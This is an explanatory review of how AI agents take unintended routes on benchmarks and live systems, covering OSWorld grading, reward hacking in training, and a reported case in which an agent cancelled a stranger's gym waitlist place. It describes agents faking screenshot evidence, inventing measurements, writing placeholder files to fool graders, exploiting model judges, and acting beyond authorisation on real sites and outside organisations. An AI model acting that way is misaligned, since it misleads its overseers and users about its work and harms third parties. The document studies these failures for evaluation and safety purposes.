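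### Fault of the agent, fault of the question, or ordinary skill?

Whether a one-search answer to the museum question counts as a shortcut depends on why someone asked it. If the question is part of a test of long searches, the agent has skipped the intended work. But a traveller who just wants the museum's name doesn't intend the agent to run five searches, and starting with the lighthouse would waste time.

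Deng and colleagues mainly blame the question, which seems right for tests and training sets, since the agent used a clue that the writer gave it and broke no rule. *SearchArt* (2026), another method for producing training questions, also addresses the problem by screening the questions. Its first check has a model attempt each question several times without search, and discards or downgrades the question if any attempt succeeds. This check alone can't catch the museum question, which one search can solve even if no model can answer it from memory. It may also miss questions that a different model can answer from memory.

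Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between intended and actual difficulty in *SciExplore*. On their questions about scientific databases, adding intended steps didn't consistently lower agents' scores. They attribute this to agents guessing a likely target and then searching for confirmation, whereas human experts tend to narrow the field with filters. They also warn that search can reinforce a wrong first guess, and note that some models scored lower with search than without it. On the 39 database questions, though, the drops for GPT-5.1 (from 17.95% to 15.38%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 20.51% to 17.95%) each amount to one question.

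Guessing early is arguably a skill. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, measured how much of each BrowseComp run went into testing specific candidates and how often the agent changed direction. Agents succeeded most when they did a lot of both. Those that tested candidates but rarely changed direction succeeded 25% of the time, and those that changed direction often without concrete candidates succeeded 26%. These are correlations, and easier questions may make it easier to do both. But they suggest that agents do badly when they cling to a guess, and that they would also do badly if they refused to guess.

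Zhou and colleagues then built this into a method in which an agent lists up to five hypotheses and investigates each one separately before committing to a direction. On a small subset of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain may come from trying several times.

The agent is more clearly at fault when it stops too soon. It can rarely tell from one page whether the conditions it has checked are enough to identify the answer. Two museums might each claim the largest collection of glass floats. An agent that accepts the first and ignores the conditions about the schoolteacher and the ferry bell may return the wrong museum. That error matters to a traveller as much as to a tester, and it is hard to detect from accuracy alone. In *CMASS*, Sol answered 90.1% of the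 questions in one set correctly but found evidence for only 75.7% of the required steps on average.

Relying on memory carries a similar risk. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, warns that an agent which answers from memory can match the accuracy of one that searches, but won't cope with questions outside its training data. Users can't easily spot such an agent if it also runs a search, because it can attach links to an answer it had already chosen. This does little harm if the pages support the answer, unless they are out of date too. If the museum has since changed its name, an agent that searches for the name it remembers may find plenty of old pages that agree.

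## How do agents complete screen-based tasks by unintended routes?

A computer-use agent can complete many screen-based tasks while barely using the screen, and it can pass some of them without doing the requested work. It may run a script, type in a page's address, read the data behind a page, or produce a file that only looks like the right result. Many tests check only the final state of the files, settings or database, so any of these routes can earn full marks.

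Much of the evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. Its 361 tasks run on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine (a simulated computer). Researchers widely use it to measure how well agents handle a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and forms that a person would use.

### What a check of the final state leaves out

One OSWorld task opens a presentation and asks the agent to duplicate the last two slides. When the agent stops, a program compares the state of the machine with a target state. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in its review of OSWorld that the program does not evaluate the steps in between. An agent therefore gets the same score if it reaches the target state through an unexpected series of actions.

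If a run takes the machine through the states s⁰, s¹, …, sᵀ, the score is

score = V(sᵀ)

where V is the verification function. The agent's actions do not appear in the formula. One agent may duplicate the slides from a menu while another runs a script that edits the presentation file. If both leave the same file behind, V returns the same score.

This is partly a strength, because a check that required particular clicks would fail an agent for using a keyboard shortcut. Judges that read screenshots have a different weakness because, according to *VeriCUA* (2026), recordings of a run miss parts of the machine's state, so a verifier has to interact with the machine to collect more evidence. For example, a screenshot might show the right numbers in a spreadsheet without showing whether the agent saved the file. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a verifier that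 runs system commands to check what an agent changed. This gives better evidence of the final state but doesn't show how the agent reached it.

### A script in place of the mouse

In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal. In another 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended GUI use. One author classified every task and the other checked a random sample. The percentages take into account how often they agreed.

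Some of the terminal tasks explicitly call for a terminal, such as one where the user wants to force a frozen program to quit "from the command line". Others leave the method open. For example, an agent can install a code editor extension through the editor's menus or with a single command.

The 30% includes many spreadsheet tasks. In one, the user wants to fill every blank cell in a range with the value of the cell above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short script can do the rest.

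These percentages describe what is possible. Epoch AI did not count how often agents actually do it, though it saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python data-handling packages when it had to collect contact details in an Excel table. It also notes that agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents limited to the GUI.

Some developers now build agents that combine GUI and command-line actions. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised OSWorld benchmark, with command-line actions making up 40.7% of all actions. The developers disclose this and present it as efficient, so it isn't cheating, but the score doesn't measure GUI skill alone.

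### Do Epoch AI's figures still hold?

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after its largest revision, so that revision doesn't make the figures obsolete. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing some 300 reported issues, including changed websites, vague instructions and faulty checks. XLANG Lab writes that it mainly changed the checks and adjusted instructions only where necessary, but Epoch AI reports that the update changed most of the instructions.

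The revised checks accept more valid methods. One task asks the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with their header rows, and the check now accepts any sensible way of joining them. Some instructions now also set limits, such as using only a program's built-in features. A check of the final state can enforce such a limit only if the forbidden method leaves a trace there.

Even after OSWorld's revision, Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of its tasks. In one, the agent must find a median price, and the answer key has 24.93 where Epoch AI calculated 25.27. An agent that calculates the median correctly fails. A near-perfect OSWorld score would be a reason to inspect the runs, because the agent would have matched wrong answers as well as right ones. XLANG Lab keeps the benchmark's target files on Hugging Face, and the test machines have internet access. Epoch AI notes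 that a model could download the files, but it knew of no case where one had.

XLANG Lab has kept editing the benchmark, and Epoch AI found that more than 10% of task instructions had changed since the July 2025 revision, so the percentages are approximate for any later version. The basic grading method has lasted, and *Work2Skill* (2026) still uses the official checks of the final state on a selected subset of 286 tasks.

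As an estimate of how much of OSWorld an agent can do without looking at the screen, Epoch AI's combined 45% now seems too low. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, ran GPT-5.5 on the benchmark twice. In one set of runs it could use only commands and code, and never saw the screen. In the other it had only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed overall and in five of the ten application groups:

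| Application | Commands only | Screen only |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | 57.7 | 42.3 |
| Chrome | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3 | 87.0 |
| Several applications together | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| All tasks | 79.1 | 77.3 |

The overall gap is about six tasks, too few to show that either method is more accurate. But the command-only agent needed about half as many steps per task, 14.3 compared with 29.0.

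If the command-only agent had passed every task in Epoch AI's two groups and no others, it would have scored about 45%, so at least 34 of its 79 percentage points came from tasks outside those groups. Different definitions may explain part of the difference, because Epoch AI considered terminals and Python scripts, while Li and colleagues also let the agent control the browser through code. They replaced OSWorld's own checks with a model judge that accepted any route to the user's goal. They reviewed the judge's verdicts by hand, but its scores aren't directly comparable with official ones.

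### A direct address in place of navigation

A web agent can skip menus and forms by going straight to the page they lead to. Many sites store a search in the URL of the results page, so an agent that knows the pattern can write a rental car's pick-up city and dates into the URL instead of filling in the search form.

OSWorld-Verified may have made this route easier. Websites often change their internal structure, which broke checks that depended on it, so XLANG Lab rewrote some of those checks to examine the page's address instead. It also added a check that accepts approximately matching addresses. These repairs are sensible, but an agent that types in the finished address leaves the browser in the same state as one that clicked through the site. XLANG Lab doesn't report how often agents type in the address.

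Opening a page by its direct address does no harm unless the navigation itself matters, since people often use bookmarks and pasted links too. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Focalboard, a project management tool, where the navigation does matter. When one user shares a board with another, it never appears in the recipient's sidebar, but the recipient can still open it through a direct link. An agent that tests sharing by pasting the link would see a working board and miss the bug.

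### Source code and data in place of the visible page

The code and data behind a page often contain what the agent needs, sometimes including information the page doesn't display. WebForge therefore encodes the confirmation codes stored in its mock sites. In Li and colleagues' OSWorld experiment, an agent that could only run commands did about as well on Chrome tasks as one that could see the pages.

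*SWEeper-Bench*, from October 2026, shows how strongly coding agents favour this route. Its 200 tasks come from real bugs in 200 open-source web applications. The agent gets the source code, a running copy of the application, a browser, and a one-sentence request to find and fix issues in some part of the application. Most of these bugs are hard to spot in the code because they appear only after a certain series of user actions.

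The normal prompt includes an instruction to test the application in the browser like a real user. Yao and colleagues removed that instruction for two models and changed nothing else. With the instruction, both models used the browser on all 200 tasks. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the browser on 2 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. The models instead read code, ran commands and sent requests directly to the application's server.

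Nobody had told either model to open the browser, so neither disobeyed an instruction. A separate agent tested each repair in the browser without seeing the code, so the habit did not earn undeserved passes. The pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5% for GLM 5.3, a loss of 24 tasks. For GPT-5.6 Luna it fell from 42.0% to 39.5%, a loss of five tasks that could be due to chance. The habit would not have lowered the pass rate on a test where commands lead to the same final state as clicks.

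These were coding agents, which usually work with files and commands, so the result may not apply to agents trained mainly on screenshots. Browsing more didn't guarantee success. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 517 browser actions per task but passed only 28.0% of them.

### A result that passes without the work

In the routes described so far, the agent still produces the result the user wanted. An agent can also pass without producing that result if the check is too weak to distinguish it from something else.

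In one OSWorld task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click and asks to zoom out a little. The spreadsheet opens at 260%, and the check requires only a lower zoom level. Epoch AI points out that an agent could pass by zooming out to an unreadable 10%. About 8% of OSWorld tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response is to report this, so an agent that declared every task impossible would score about 8%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that passes tasks by returning nothing, even though it can't look up information or interpret ticket rules.

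Agents sometimes fake the evidence that a task requires. *WeaveBench* has 114 tasks that require both GUI work and commands, and many also require screenshots as proof. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reorder five sections of a document with the Navigator panel in LibreOffice Writer, then supply three screenshots of the panel in use. Instead, it unpacked the document file, reordered the sections in the underlying text and repacked the file. It then created dialog boxes labelled "Navigator panel" and took screenshots of those.

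The agent took two shortcuts in that run, and they differed in seriousness. It ignored an instruction about how to make the edited file, although the file may have been just what a user needed. The screenshots were false evidence that it had followed the instruction.

In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to measure a score from the screen of a word game. It chose 183 as a plausible number without measuring anything and wrote that in its report. The report would look the same if the agent had measured 183, so only the trajectory shows that it invented the number.

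Li and colleagues therefore use a judge that inspects the trajectory as well as the files. A run scores zero if the judge finds strong evidence of a shortcut. Otherwise,

score = min(P, D)

where P is the average of eight ratings of the run and D is the score for the files it produced. A run passes at 0.8. For example, good files with D = 0.9 still fail if P is 0.7.

A judge that saw only the files passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of tasks, while the full judge passed it on 33.3%. The 20.2-point gap doesn't measure how often the model cheated, because P also covers things like efficiency, and an honest but clumsy run can fail on it. In a more direct estimate, Li and colleagues examined 2,209 runs by three models and attributed 35.2% of the 1,735 failures to faked evidence, invented numbers or avoiding a required GUI, which is about 28% of all runs. All the agents had been explicitly told not to fabricate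 anything and could skip a deliverable if they said why.

An agent may reason openly about what the grader will check. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that had to extract figures from financial documents, working in a terminal rather than a GUI. It accidentally deleted the documents, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice table by hand. It wrote in its reasoning that the evaluation "likely checks the final state", but the run scored zero.

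### Audits that set out to break the tests

Researchers have also looked for weak checks on purpose. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a 2026 audit by Hao Wang and others, *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, in which agents received instructions that encouraged them to exploit flaws in benchmarks, and did so. Their methods included changing test outcomes and using records of how a benchmark was built. The exploits worked on every task in some benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues give no figures for OSWorld or for WebArena, a widely used benchmark of browser tasks.

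Wang and the other auditors built these exploits to show that they were possible. A rate of 100% means that every task in a benchmark could be exploited, but it doesn't measure how often an agent cheats when simply asked to do the task.

An earlier audit by another team covered both OSWorld and WebArena. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that seven of the ten benchmarks it examined contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. WebArena relies partly on a model to judge answers, and that model made simple mistakes, such as treating 45 + 8 as equal to 63. An agent can therefore pass with a wrong answer without attacking the judge.

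### When training rewards the shortcut

A weak check does more damage in training than in a test, because reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including an unintended route.

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents built on two models to do OSWorld tasks under several rewards, then scored them all with rule-based checks on separate test tasks. When CUAJudge, a model judge that reads the screenshots of a run, replaced the rule-based reward, average test success fell from 30.15% to 25.11% for Qwen3-VL-8B but rose from 22.91% to 24.50% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The rise is small enough to be due to chance. The fall doesn't show that the agents exploited the judge, because an inaccurate judge can make training less effective even if agents don't exploit it.

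Rule-based checks make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues compared them with a different model judge on about 1,000 trajectories. The two methods gave different verdicts on 71, and human reviewers agreed with the judge more often than with the rules.

*Gaia2* (2026) describes a clear exploit, although the agent called software tools directly instead of using a GUI. During training, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its outputs, which overwhelmed the model judging its runs and led it to pass bad ones. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on output style.

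The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes GUI agents trained with rewards from models, and manual inspection found no substantial signs that the agents exploited those rewards.

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent shortcuts when they create the training tasks. For each task, one AI agent, the Generator, builds the starting state and an example of the finished state. A separate agent, the Discriminator, sees the instruction and both states, but not the scripts that produced them, and writes the program that assigns the reward.

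Using separate agents to build a task's finished state and to write its reward matters because an agent that does both tends to write a reward that re-checks its own construction steps. For example, if the task is to sort a spreadsheet by date and save it as "report", the script that builds the finished state creates a file with that name, and the agent might then write a reward that mainly checks for the file. An agent in training could earn that reward with an unsorted sheet. A separate reward-writing agent that knows only the instruction has more reason to check whether the dates are in order.

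A third agent sends the other two back to work until the reward program distinguishes the starting state from the finished one. Several model votes then screen each task for problems, including exploit risk, and another model attempts the task to confirm it can be solved. The pipeline produced 32,112 tasks.

These precautions don't rule out exploits, because a reward can distinguish an untouched spreadsheet from a finished one and still accept a fake that nobody thought to test. Training on these tasks raised the OSWorld-Verified scores of two Qwen models, one from 54.5% to 62.1% and the other from 62.2% to 72.6%. These gains are good evidence that the tasks are useful but weak evidence that the agents learned no shortcuts, since OSWorld-Verified also checks only the final state.

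### Is using a script a shortcut?

Someone who wants the blank cells in a spreadsheet filled probably doesn't care whether the agent clicks on them or uses a script, and they can run a script again next month. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a benchmark of general computer use.

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) treats GUIs and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange commands directly, as two ways of operating the same software. It predicts that sufficiently capable agents will do equally well with either. On tasks from four competitions, the same model's GUI and API scores were within four points of each other, and the GUI score was higher in two of the competitions.

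That comparison is informative because it measured each interface separately. When an agent can choose between interfaces, a single score doesn't show how well it would do with only one. To measure that, researchers have to prohibit the alternatives. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), for instance, instructs agents not to open a terminal or scripting console, even through the GUI, and not to edit task files directly.

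The distinction matters when a user's software has no command line, and when a script and an open program interfere with each other. In one *WeaveBench* run, GPT-5.4 correctly edited a document's file while LibreOffice still showed the old version. The agent treated the old text on the screen as proof that its edit had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote the correct file with an outdated one.

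Results from real users suggest that skill with scripts doesn't fully carry over to users' own tasks. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people set tasks and judge the results. CoAct-1, an agent that can write and run code, had led OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 with 60.76%, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the users' tasks, people judged CoAct-1 correct 41.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 52.0%. This reversal doesn't prove that scripts had inflated CoAct-1's earlier score, because CoAct-1 had only 110 votes and the users' tasks were more varied. The researchers found that agents with extra tools often failed on these tasks because they chose the wrong tool or used it badly.

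## What happens when a live website permits more than its rules allow?

When a live website's software accepts an action that the site's rules forbid, an agent can take that action and may harm another customer. In April 2026, during everyday use, not a test, an agent booking gym classes for a man in Melbourne reportedly removed a stranger from a waitlist and then couldn't restore the stranger's place.

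### The gym booking

ABC News in Australia published the story on 10 August. The user, Andrew Bird, is head of AI at the technology company Affinda, according to Men's Fitness. He was experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects to a model the user chooses and can take instructions over WhatsApp. Bird had used the agent to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, the model was Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 had also recovered BrowseComp's protected answers.

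Bird asked the agent to get him into a popular morning class. Minutes later, it reported a way to reserve classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for another class that week, and he asked if the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and that Bird was now third.

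Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* includes the agent's explanation that the software did check identity for bookings and waitlist sign-ups, so the agent couldn't add the stranger again on their behalf. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent apologised and promised not to touch anyone else's spot. Bird then had it email the software's provider about the flaw and approved the message before it was sent, but nobody appears to have told the person who lost their place.

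IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* wrongly reports that Bird took first place. Removing the first person moved everyone else up by one, so Bird gained one place and still had two people ahead of him.

### Rules on the page and checks underneath

A website's visible pages usually show visitors what they may do, for example by greying out dates that are too far ahead. A server then receives each request and either carries it out or rejects it. If the developers put a limit only in the visible pages, the server will accept a request that breaks it. IBTimes UK reports that the gym's software had this weakness.

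Let R be the set of actions that a site's rules allow, and E the set that its server accepts. The gap between them is

E \ R

which contains every action that the server accepts although the rules forbid it. In the gym case, going by the agent's messages and assuming that members may not cancel each other's places, the two sets compare like this:

| Action | In R (rules allow it) | In E (server accepts it) |
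|---|---|---|
| Booking a class for yourself within the permitted period | Yes | Yes |
| Booking a class beyond that period | No | Yes |
| Joining a waitlist as another member | No | No |
| Cancelling another member's place | No | Yes |

The software allowed both the early booking and the cancellation, although the rules did not. The agent couldn't repair the damage because restoring the stranger would have meant joining the waitlist as another member, which the software correctly blocked (third row).

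A gym member who uses only the visible pages will rarely find such a gap, because the pages have no button for cancelling someone else's place. An agent that sends requests straight to the server is more likely to find one. Some models work this way by default, as both models in the *SWEeper-Bench* comparison did when nobody told them to use the browser. This did no harm on a test copy of an application, but on a live site it can lead an agent to actions the owner never meant to offer.

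A server's acceptance of a request is weak evidence that the rules allow it. Site owners leave many rules unenforced, such as the mock airline's limit on student fares, because checks take effort to build and most customers comply anyway. The gym's software also differs from an access gate such as a login. Bird was a customer, so the dispute is about what his agent did in the software, not whether it could enter.

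The early booking harmed other members by taking a place before they could book it, in classes that Bird wanted because they filled quickly. This harm is harder to see than the harm from the cancellation because nobody lost an existing place.

### Before or after the question?

Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Bird asked to move up. The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts the cancellation first. It writes that the agent removed the stranger unprompted while testing what it could do, and that Bird learned of this when he asked about the waitlist. Men's Fitness similarly writes that the agent reported it had "already" cancelled the place.

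Other outlets, including Axios, Tom's Hardware, the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, and The Indian Express in *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), put Bird's question first. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* doesn't mention the question and records only that the agent removed the other member "while testing the capability".

Most outlets retell the same ABC story, so counting them can't settle whether the agent cancelled the other person's booking before or after Bird asked about moving up the list. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. The agent reports the early bookings, Bird asks whether he can move to the top of the list, and the agent then tells him that it "had kicked another gym-goer off the list" as part of testing its capabilities. The passage gives the order of the messages, but "had kicked" is consistent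 with either timing.

The cancellation seems more likely to have come after the question. The agent's message reads like a reply, since it ends by telling Bird his new position. The BBC, which quotes Bird's blog post, also puts the question first. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* says the agent replied only "after some time", which would fit with it working on the request. The booking system's log or the agent's trajectory could show when the cancellation happened, but the accounts quote only the messages.

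If the cancellation came first, the agent took a stranger's place before anyone had asked it to do anything about the waitlist. If the cancellation came after Bird's request, Bird had set the goal but had not told the agent how to achieve it.

### How well supported is the story?

Nearly all the evidence comes from Bird and the messages his agent sent him. The booking software's provider told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic didn't respond. Bird declined a BBC interview and has deleted his blog post without explaining why.

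Some readers of Schneier's blog doubted the story. One distrusted it because Bird has a financial interest in making AI look capable. Another noticed that the ABC described the early bookings as "months" ahead in one place and "several weeks" in another. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* raises the broader suspicion that such stories can work as advertising, because an agent that goes too far looks powerful. These doubts justify caution, but they aren't evidence that the event didn't happen. The reported flaw is also ordinary, so an agent wouldn't need implausible skill to exploit it.

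Even if the messages are genuine, they are the agent's account of its own work, and agents sometimes misreport what they did, as GPT-5.5 did with its faked screenshots. The agent gave Bird a specific identifier for the person it said it had removed, which makes it less likely, but not impossible, that it made the account up.

News reports disagree about whether the agent made the early bookings. The BBC reports that it did, while Tom's Hardware writes that it only offered Bird the option. The ABC says the agent had "discovered a way" to make them, which fits the Tom's Hardware account.

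Official-looking records do little to confirm the case. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published a notice that cites the ABC's report. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) classes the case as an AI incident, but an AI system wrote the page's explanation, and the page carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

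### The user, the site or the agent?

The security researcher Florian Roth objected to the media's framing of the story. The Next Web reports that he argued Bird had explicitly asked whether the agent could put him first when no legitimate feature could do that. On this view, the agent was acting on its user's suggestion.

Roth is right that the question invited the agent to look for a way to move up the list. But Bird asked whether it was possible, and "no" would have been a complete answer, like the honest failure in the flight example. The Next Web replies to Roth that the cancellation came before the question, but the order of events is disputed.

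Engadget offers another defence of Bird, arguing that AI companies routinely advertise agents by showing them make bookings, and that a customer can hardly be expected to add that the agent shouldn't hack anything or remove anyone from a waitlist. This is a good defence of his original request for a class, but it is weaker for his question about the waitlist, which he asked after the agent had told him that it could get around the gym's booking limit.

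Others put more blame on the software. Graham Barlow, in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, thinks the main failing was how easily the agent got past the gym's system, according to The Next Web. Schneier expects AI systems to find and exploit any existing vulnerability, so defences have to improve quickly. Bill Simpson-Young, who heads the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, told the ABC that the world runs on software "that has holes" and that capable agents working at speed will make this unworkable.

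The criticism of the software is fair, since a working check would have prevented the cancellation. But it doesn't explain why the agent tried the cancellation on a real person's place. On a live system, this kind of test does real harm if it succeeds.

The agent's messages suggest that it could recognise the limit. It told Bird that the software had "zero" checks on cancelling other people's reservations and later called this a security bug, which makes sense only if members aren't supposed to do that. The messages don't show that the agent considered this before it acted, because a model can describe a flaw correctly without applying the same standard to its own actions.

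Barlow thinks that agents cheat because nobody has told them what counts as cheating. He now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before taking any irreversible action. The agent would have avoided both breaches if it had obeyed such an instruction. His explanation fits the coding tests in which Claude models seemed to obey stated limits but not to infer unstated ones. Neither those tests nor the gym case shows whether the added instruction works reliably.

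Men's Fitness assigns blame more widely. It rejects the phrase "go rogue" because Bird had given the agent internet access and permission to take live actions, and the agent then used a method he had not requested or approved.

### What the Australian Signals Directorate advised

The day after the ABC's report, ASD (2026) described the behaviour as specification gaming. According to the notice, the agent achieved what its user had requested in a way he hadn't explicitly approved. That isn't quite right, because Bird asked for first place and got third. If the agent made the early bookings, they fit the label better, because they would have given Bird what he wanted by breaking a limit he hadn't asked it to break.

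The notice advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to limit the access they give them, and to have a person review and approve their actions. The first precaution wouldn't have helped much here, because booking a gym class seems low-risk and Bird couldn't have judged the danger without knowing about the software flaw. Approval would have helped if it had covered the cancellation, because the agent would have had to ask before removing anyone.

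ASD recommends that organisations that build websites scan their software for vulnerabilities and use suitable authentication, which establishes who a user is. The gym's software could tell members apart, since it blocked one member from making a booking on another's behalf. But for cancellations it seems to have lacked authorisation, which checks whether a member may perform a given action.

Some companies sell authorisation as a separate product for agents. The Next Web reports that Arcade, a startup that raised $60 million in June, is building a layer outside the agent that checks each request against what the user may do, so the agent can't approve its own actions. The layer can enforce only the site rules it contains. A layer that allowed Bird to cancel reservations, without restricting him to his own, would have let the request through.

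### Who is liable?

Hayden Delaney, a technology and privacy partner at the law firm Thomsons, told the ABC that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. According to The Next Web, he listed who might be liable instead: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable system. Existing law might apply to someone who acted recklessly or a business that supplied a defective service. The outcome would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks people could reasonably have foreseen, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. Delaney described this as an unknown area of Australian law.

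Criminal liability would be harder to establish. IBTimes UK identifies three offences in the Commonwealth Criminal Code that cover this kind of conduct. Accessing or modifying restricted data without authorisation carries up to two years in prison, and an unauthorised modification that impairs data carries up to ten. All three require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. In every account, Bird learned about the cancellation only after it happened. IBTimes UK found no report of charges.

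By the time Bird asked about the waitlist, his agent had told him that it could get past the gym's booking limit. A court might ask whether that warning made a second breach foreseeable. It could ask the same question about the companies involved, since developers have published reports of agents exceeding their limits. But most of those reports came out in July and August, after the gym case in April.

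### Other agents on real systems

The gym story attracted attention partly because AI companies had just disclosed more serious incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Most of these incidents came from cybersecurity tests, in which the companies or their contractors had asked the models to attack something.

Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three outside organisations during testing, two of which hadn't noticed. The headline's image of a cage is misleading. According to The Indian Express, a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the real internet, and Anthropic stressed that the models had not deliberately tried to escape. They mistook the organisations' systems for part of the exercise. Meta reported a similar mistake in an outside firm's test, during which Meta's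 model exploited a flaw in another company's service.

The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs, The Next Web reports. Some runs may have included several, so at most 16% included any. This rate comes from one set of tests and can't be applied to people's everyday errands. The evidence for those is individual stories, such as Engadget's account of an assistant that repeatedly deleted a Meta executive's emails after being told to stop.

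The gym case only loosely resembles what happened in Anthropic's tests, although The Next Web calls it "the same failure" on a smaller scale. Anthropic's models were told to attack and were wrong about which systems they were attacking, whereas Bird's agent had no such instructions, and nothing in its messages suggests that it took the gym's site for a simulation. Telling a model that its target is real may therefore help in cases like Anthropic's but not in cases like Bird's. Even in Anthropic's tests, evidence that the targets were real helped only some of the time. The company's latest model stopped once it realised that it was on the open internet, but an older one sometimes continued after seeing such evidence.

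## Do agents swap the requested item for an easier one?

Agents sometimes swap the requested item for an easier one, and they don't always tell the user. The clearest measurements come from research tasks in which the agent couldn't open the requested page and had no valid substitute. Thirteen models reported this correctly in 58% of cases on average, with a range of 19% to 88% across models. Shopping tests are weaker evidence of honesty because they mainly count missed conditions.

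### Substitution and relaxation

Take an invented request for "a waterproof, insulated jacket in green, under $120". The shop has three jackets that come close:

| Jacket | Waterproof | Insulated | Green | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No, only black | $110 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | $135 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | $95 |

An agent that buys jacket A drops the colour condition, which is constraint relaxation, as with the non-refundable ticket in the flight example. Buying a green poncho instead of a jacket is target substitution. The two categories overlap, since buying a black jacket instead of a green one also substitutes a different item.

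In research tasks, the item that agents swap is often a source. Suppose a user asks for a number from a published journal article. The agent can't open the article, so it takes the number from an earlier draft and presents it as the published number. The draft has the same title and authors, so the user may not notice, even if the number changed before publication.

### When nothing meets every condition

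In the notation that Deng and colleagues use for search questions, C is the full set of conditions and Ans(P) is the list of candidates that meet every condition in P. If P contains only some of the conditions in C, then

Ans(C) ⊆ Ans(P)

because anything that meets all the conditions also meets some of them. Dropping a condition can therefore add acceptable results but never remove any. Loosening one, such as raising the price limit to $140, has the same effect.

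In the jacket shop, no jacket meets every condition, so Ans(C) is empty and the correct reply is "none". An agent that has to return something can always drop a condition. Jacket A becomes acceptable without the colour condition, jacket B without the price limit, and jacket C without the insulation requirement.

A real agent sees search results instead of the full list, so an empty page doesn't prove that nothing exists. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a job-search service that returns a success code but no results for the job types "internship" and "freelance" because it doesn't recognise those terms. An agent that concluded there were no internships would be wrong, so an honest reply includes what the agent searched for as well as what it failed to find.

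Matching items can also be visible only after the agent opens a product page. In an example from *SkillForge* (2026), a shopping agent decided that no visible result met every condition and used a stored routine named "Fallback to Best Match". The routine sent it to the page of the closest candidate, where it found more flavours and sizes and bought a suitable pack of sesame seeds for $34.44. Without the routine, the agent would have given up the search too early.

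### How partial credit rewards a near miss

The scoring of an early and much-used shopping test, *WebShop* (2022), shows how a grader can encourage relaxation. The agent shops in a simulated store with more than a million real Amazon products, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after it buys something. *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) gives the formula as

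r = r_type · (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U is what the instruction asks for, and Y is what the purchased product has. The subscripts refer to attributes (such as "waterproof"), options the buyer selects (such as a colour) and price. The bracketed price term is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type lowers the reward for an item that has similar attributes but is obviously a different type of product.

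The jacket request has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. Jacket A is the right type of product, has both attributes and is cheap enough, but misses the option:

r = 1 · (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 3/4

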